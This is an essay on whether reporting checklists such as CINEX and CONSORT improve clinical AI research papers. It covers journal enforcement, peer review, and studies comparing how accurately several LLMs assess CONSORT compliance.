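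CONSORT, the reporting guideline for clinical trials, first appeared in 1996 and has a longer record than CINEX. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) summarises evidence that abstracts in five leading journals met 67% of CONSORT's requirements overall, and that heart failure trials stayed between 60% and 70% over two decades. If CINEX follows the same course, researchers will still be omitting many details in the 2040s. These figures don't show that CONSORT had no effect, because nobody knows how researchers would have reported trials without it.

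### Can journals enforce a checklist?

Of the 53 papers in the COVID-19 study, 44 were in journals with a policy on sharing data or code, but only four were in journals that recommended the TRIPOD reporting guideline to authors. Sixteen papers stated that they followed TRIPOD, and seven supplied a completed checklist.

Singh argues that a mandatory checklist works better than a recommendation. This is plausible, but the evidence cited is thin. One reference is a before-and-after study at a single surgical journal, and another is the protocol for a systematic review, which has no results.

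Peer reviewers can't be relied on to catch problems either. Tsybulnik and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers inserted nine significant errors into trial manuscripts, and reviewers found an average of three. Missing details are probably easier to spot than errors if someone looks for them.

A journal could therefore start with a few items that an editorial assistant can check in minutes. For a symptom study, these might be the number of patients, their age and sex, the four counts for each symptom, and either the annotation guideline or a reason for withholding it. The assistant can check whether the guideline is in the supplement, but not whether it is clear. Few authors would withdraw a paper to avoid adding a table they already have.

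### Can an LLM do the checking?

Checking a paper against a full checklist takes much longer, so researchers have tested whether LLMs can help. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, used six LLMs to check whether 41 trials of medical AI reported the 11 items that CONSORT-AI adds to CONSORT. They compared the answers with those from an earlier human review. The best model's answers matched the reviewers' on 86.5% of items, and the worst model's on 61.9%. The best was a version of GPT-4 and the worst a version of GPT-3.5.

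At 86.5%, a model would get one or two of the 11 items wrong in each paper. If it did equally well on CINEX, it would get roughly four of the 29 wrong. Performance also varied between items, which an overall figure doesn't show. The six models agreed with the reviewers only 48.8% of the time, on average, about whether the paper stated which input data the AI could accept.

Some of these errors may be the reviewers'. Luo and colleagues also judged the 41 trials themselves and agreed with the earlier review at a kappa of 0.65. The best model scored 81.6% against their judgements. They ran the models in April 2024, so current models may well do better.

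Their paper also has a small reporting problem. It gives figures for "recall" but calculates them by dividing true positives by the sum of true positives and false positives, which is the formula for precision. Readers can notice this because the team printed the formula, which CINEX item 25 calls for.

Tsybulnik and colleagues had three newer LLMs score the same 20 trials with the same instructions, and found that the choice of model mattered a great deal.

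| Model | Average compliance with CONSORT | Trials that scored at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.8% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.7% | 0 |

A journal that rejected papers scoring below 90% would accept five of these trials based on one model's scores and none based on the others'. The models' ratings mostly matched on whether a paper stated its background and objectives, but not on whether it explained why the trial ended. No person scored the trials, so it isn't clear which model was most accurate. All three scores are also somewhat too low, because items that did not apply to a trial counted as failures.

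LLMs therefore seem more useful for helping authors than for deciding what to publish. An author can dismiss a false alarm about a missing number of patients in a minute, but the same mistake does much more harm if it leads a journal to reject the paper automatically. Nobody appears to have tested an LLM on CINEX yet.

*Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* describes a different use, in which an LLM rewrites a surgical trial's abstract from the full paper to cover more CONSORT items. Such a tool could copy the number of patients from the methods section into the abstract. It could not supply a number missing from the paper, and someone would need to check that it had not made one up.

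### Do checklists just produce box-ticking?

Critics can reasonably object that researchers can get credit for completing a checklist even if their study is poor. The number of checklists is also growing. By February 2023 there were already 24 reporting guidelines for medical AI, with 704 items between them, and TRIPOD+AI, TRIPOD-LLM, REFINE and CINEX have appeared since. Researchers faced with several overlapping lists may well fill them in carelessly, for example by writing "see Methods" beside every item.

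The objection is strongest for vague items, such as a request to describe the population, which an author can satisfy with one uninformative sentence. An author who is asked for the number of patients has to give a number. Even an embarrassing answer is useful. If a team has to report that one person labelled all the notes and nobody measured agreement, readers learn something they would otherwise have to guess.

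A checklist might also improve the study itself if researchers read it early enough. A team that knows from the start that it must report inter-annotator agreement has a reason to hire a second labeller, but by the day of submission it is too late to do so. None of the adherence studies above tests this, because they measure what papers report and not how well researchers did the work.

### CINEX after four months

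There is almost no evidence yet on whether researchers use CINEX. A study that followed it from the start could hardly have been published by December 2026. Reichenpfader and colleagues state that they have not measured its effect on reporting.

The CINEX protocol by Reichenpfader and colleagues has few citations, and they provide little evidence about whether researchers use the checklist. The journal that published the protocol lists only two works that cite it, an article about AI and academic publishing and another about the rice bean, a food crop. Sivaraman and colleagues include CINEX in their reference list, but this doesn't show that they used the checklist.

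A test of whether requiring a checklist improves reporting would be fairly simple to design. Several journals could randomly choose half of their submissions on clinical text and require a completed CINEX checklist for those. People who did not know which papers were in which group would then score the published versions. If a third of papers normally describe their patients' demographics, the journals would need about 140 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to one half. CINEX has no item on demographics, so the journals would have to add one first.
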